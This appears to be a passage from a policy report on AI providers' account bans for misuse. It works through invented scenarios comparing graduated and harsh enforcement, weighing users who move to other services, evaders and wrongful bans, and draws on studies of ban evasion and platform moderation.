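AI companies could compare account records to find out how often banned users move to another service. One provider could draw a random sample of the accounts it banned in a month and give a second provider coded versions of their email addresses or phone numbers. The second provider would count how many matching accounts opened, or became much more active, in the weeks before and after the ban. A rise after the ban would indicate that users had moved, and the second provider could also check whether those accounts were misusing its service. The count would be a minimum, because it would miss anyone who used new contact details or an open-weight model.

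Cooperation between AI providers could also make bans more effective. OpenAI already shares technical details of some hacking cases with other companies, and it was able to connect "A2Z" to the operation on Claude only because Anthropic had published its findings. If several large providers acted on each other's evidence, a professional group would lose several tools at once and would have to use weaker services or run models on its own machines. AI enforcement would then be more like the coordinated police action against sellers of denial-of-service attacks, which reduced attacks for only about six weeks.

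Like strict identity checks, shared bans would make false positives much worse. One mistake could shut an ordinary customer out of most of the best models, while a committed offender could still use Kimi and DeepSeek. Sharing bans is easier to defend for organised groups that investigators have studied closely than for the millions of accounts that software closes automatically.

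## Adding up the effects: a worked calculation

Harsher enforcement can deter some users, provoke others and send others to a different service. A calculation can show how these effects combine and which matter most, but it can't settle whether harsh enforcement works, because providers haven't published the necessary data. Every figure in the scenarios below is invented for illustration.

### The formula

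For each group of violators, the number of successful acts of misuse in a month is

misuse = users × attempts × (share evading × success rate here + share leaving × success rate elsewhere)

An attempt succeeds if the user gets help they can use. Users who comply add nothing to the total. "Leaving" covers only people who keep misusing AI elsewhere, so someone who closes an account and gives up counts as complying.

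Models of AI misuse often have a similar structure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) combines the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage per attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) treats account bans as extra time an offender has to spend. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so in this model a ban can slow misuse but never provoke more of it. The formula also has no term for users who move to a rival service.

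Clymer and colleagues warn that they used a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The example here deserves even less trust because nobody estimated its inputs.

### Two invented scenarios

Suppose a service has 20,000 casual violators who each make 2 attempts a month, and 500 committed ones who each make 40. If nobody complies, that is 40,000 casual and 20,000 committed attempts a month. Suppose also that attempts succeed 30% of the time on this service and 20% elsewhere.

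Under graduated enforcement, the provider warns most people first and bans those who persist. Under harsh enforcement, it bans people at the first violation it detects and gives no explanation. The safeguards that block requests are the same in both cases. Users respond in these invented proportions:

| | Comply | Leave | Evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, graduated enforcement | 80% | 10% | 10% |
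| Casual, harsh enforcement | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| Committed, graduated enforcement | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Committed, harsh enforcement | 10% | 45% | 45% |

Harsh enforcement here drives away some casual users who would have heeded a warning, and makes a few more evade out of resentment. It keeps more committed users off the service, but none of them give up. The formula then produces these monthly totals:

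| Successful acts of misuse (invented) | Graduated | Harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Casual, on this service | 40,000 × 0.10 × 0.3 = 1,200 | 40,000 × 0.12 × 0.3 = 1,440 |
| Casual, elsewhere | 40,000 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 800 | 40,000 × 0.18 × 0.2 = 1,440 |
| Committed, on this service | 20,000 × 0.60 × 0.3 = 3,600 | 20,000 × 0.45 × 0.3 = 2,700 |
| Committed, elsewhere | 20,000 × 0.30 × 0.2 = 1,200 | 20,000 × 0.45 × 0.2 = 1,800 |
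| **All misuse on this service** | **4,800** | **4,140** |
| **All misuse everywhere** | **6,800** | **7,380** |

Misuse on the service falls by 14%, while total misuse rises by 9%. The provider could honestly report that harsh enforcement had worked.

Casual users account for the increase in this example. They commit 880 more acts of misuse, of which most (640) come from people who left and the rest (240) from people who evade.

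Harsh enforcement moves 3,000 of committed users' attempts a month to services where 20% succeed instead of 30%, which means 300 fewer acts of misuse a month. That lower success rate is the only benefit of harsh enforcement.

### When committed users do more harm

So far, the calculation treats every act of misuse as equally harmful. For cyberattacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks by their success rate and by the harm each successful attack does. It also sorts attackers into five tiers, from unskilled people who attack in large numbers to states.

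With only two groups, a single weight is enough. Let w be the harm of a committed user's act compared with a casual user's. Harsh enforcement reduces total harm if

300 × w > 880

so w has to be more than about 2.9. That seems a low bar if the committed users are spying on dissidents and the casual ones are making insulting pictures. It is less obviously low for scammers who only want a message translated.

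Even when harsh enforcement reduces total harm, the reduction is small. At w = 10, total harm is 50,000 under graduated enforcement and 47,880 under harsh enforcement, a reduction of about 4%. The reduction can't exceed about 6% at any weight, because harsh enforcement prevents only 300 of the committed users' 4,800 acts.

Nobody has measured w. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) tries to judge how much more harm attackers did with AI than without it from the speed, scale and depth of their operations. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical misuse, so we can't use them to estimate an average. Expert opinion may not settle the question either. The cybersecurity experts Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about how AI changes quantities, including damage, than about how it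 changes the chance of success.

### When misuse succeeds more often elsewhere

The success rate on other services has a large effect on the result. These figures change that one input and keep everything else the same:

| Success rate elsewhere (invented) | Total misuse, graduated | Total misuse, harsh | Harsh enforcement reduces harm if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,800 | 5,760 | 0.9 |
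| 20% | 6,800 | 7,380 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 7,300 | 8,190 | 6.9 |
| 30% | 7,800 | 9,000 | No value is high enough |

At 30%, committed users succeed as often elsewhere as they did on the provider's service, so driving them away doesn't reduce their misuse. At higher rates, harsh enforcement increases misuse by both groups. In all four rows, misuse on the provider's service falls from 4,800 to 4,140, so its own data can't show which row applies.

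Tests of other models suggest that 20% could be too low. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. About a third gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Two models with no safety training left complied with 89% and 100% of requests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, allow help with developing cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on American models.

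However, a model that complies with a harmful request may not be able to carry it out well. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. The gap in ability matters more for hacking than for writing scam messages, so a more realistic calculation would use a separate rate for each kind of misuse.

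The comparison also depends on how strong the provider's own safeguards are. The Canadian audit described at the start suggested that driving misusers away could do the most harm when those safeguards are unusually strong.

### When the penalty provokes casual users

In the harsh scenario, 12% of casual users evade, compared with 10% under graduated enforcement. If resentment had no effect and the share stayed at 10%, total misuse under harsh enforcement would be 7,140, still more than 6,800. In this example, displacement alone is enough to make harsh enforcement backfire.

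If 20% of casual users evaded, and the additional evaders would otherwise have complied, the total would rise to 8,340 and misuse on the service to 5,100. Misuse on the service would exceed the 4,800 under graduated enforcement once more than 17.5% of casual users evaded.

Defiance can also lead the same people to try more often. If the 12% who evade (2,400 people) each made 3 attempts a month instead of 2, misuse on the provider's own service would be 4,860, slightly more than under graduated enforcement.

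Evidence from Reddit's 2020 closures suggests that strong reactions are uncommon. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) found that 5% of users became much more toxic, by more than 70% of the typical level before the closures. A follow-up, *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), found that 16% of users became both more toxic and more active. Some of those increases were presumably small, and rude comments are a poor stand-in for misuse of AI.

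The closest figures for chatbots come from *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026), which analysed public logs of people using ChatGPT models to write stories. After the model refused a sensitive request, 17% of the next prompts repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after it answered one. For the average user, about 36% of the repeats after a refusal got an answer, close to the invented success rate of 30%.

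But most of this was probably not misuse. The sensitive requests were for sexual or crude stories, and the repeats followed refusals, not bans. Refusals also seldom seemed to provoke jailbreaks in the logs. When users kept revising a story prompt and tried a jailbreak at some point, the original version already contained one 83% of the time.

The logs also give reason to doubt the formula's assumption that everyone in a group makes the same number of attempts. Among the users who revised their prompts, the median user had one set of related prompts, while the most active user had 5,560. If the casual users who evade are also the most active, the formula underestimates how much misuse they commit.

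### When fewer attempts succeed here

Harsh enforcement would look better if it also stopped more attempts at misuse. Suppose the harsh provider improves its safeguards, so that 25% of attempts on its service succeed instead of 30%. Total misuse then falls to 6,690, slightly below the 6,800 under graduated enforcement.

The graduated provider could improve its safeguards in the same way, which would bring its total to 6,000, so this result doesn't support harsher bans. Better blocking reduces misuse under both approaches, and a provider that improves its safeguards and makes its penalties harsher at the same time could easily credit the penalties for the reduction.

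### The shares nobody has measured

The calculation depends most on the shares of users who comply, leave or evade, and no AI provider has published those shares for any kind of penalty. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans and how many users appeal, but not what banned users do next.

For casual users, the best evidence on compliance is the Facebook study in which deleting a comment and warning its author roughly halved violations over the next week. The study supports a high compliance rate under graduated enforcement, but it doesn't show how much lower the rate would be under immediate bans.

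The 18% departure rate under harsh enforcement is invented, but it is close to the 15.6% of users who stopped posting on Reddit after the closures. In 14 of the 15 communities that Cima and colleagues studied, those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. But the study couldn't track departing users on other sites, and some of them would have left anyway.

Many of the casual users who leave may stop misusing AI rather than move elsewhere, since studies of displacement usually find that only part of the activity moves. If half of them stopped, total misuse would be 6,400 under graduated enforcement and 6,660 under harsh enforcement. The value of w at which harsh enforcement reduces harm would fall from 2.9 to 1.9.

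*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* supports the assumption that committed users evade bans more often. Wikipedia editors who came back after a ban had previously been active for a median of 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with 4 hours and 3 edits for other banned editors. The study also cites Reddit's estimate that moderators identify 10% of people who evade bans, so a provider that counted only the returning users it caught could badly underestimate evasion.

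The formula also assumes that a user either evades or leaves, which doesn't fit the groups OpenAI has found using several models at once.

### The cost to innocent users

The formula counts only misuse, so it leaves out the people whom the provider bans by mistake. Suppose harsh enforcement wrongly bans 2,000 more people a month, and each of them loses as much as a casual act of misuse costs its victim. Harsh enforcement then reduces total harm only if

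300 × w > 880 + 2,000

so w has to be more than 9.6 instead of 2.9.

The estimate of 2,000 additional wrongful bans may be too low. In the earlier example, about half of the people the accurate detector flagged were innocent. A harsh provider that banned everyone flagged could wrongly ban about as many people as there are violators. With 20,000 additional wrongful bans, w would have to be about 70.

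The true number of mistaken bans is unknown. Anthropic overturned about 7,000 bans a month in the first half of 2026, but overturns are not a count of mistakes.

The loss from each mistake also varies with what the user had stored in the account. A provider that wants to keep severe penalties can reduce the total loss by having people review cases before a ban, as in the earlier example.
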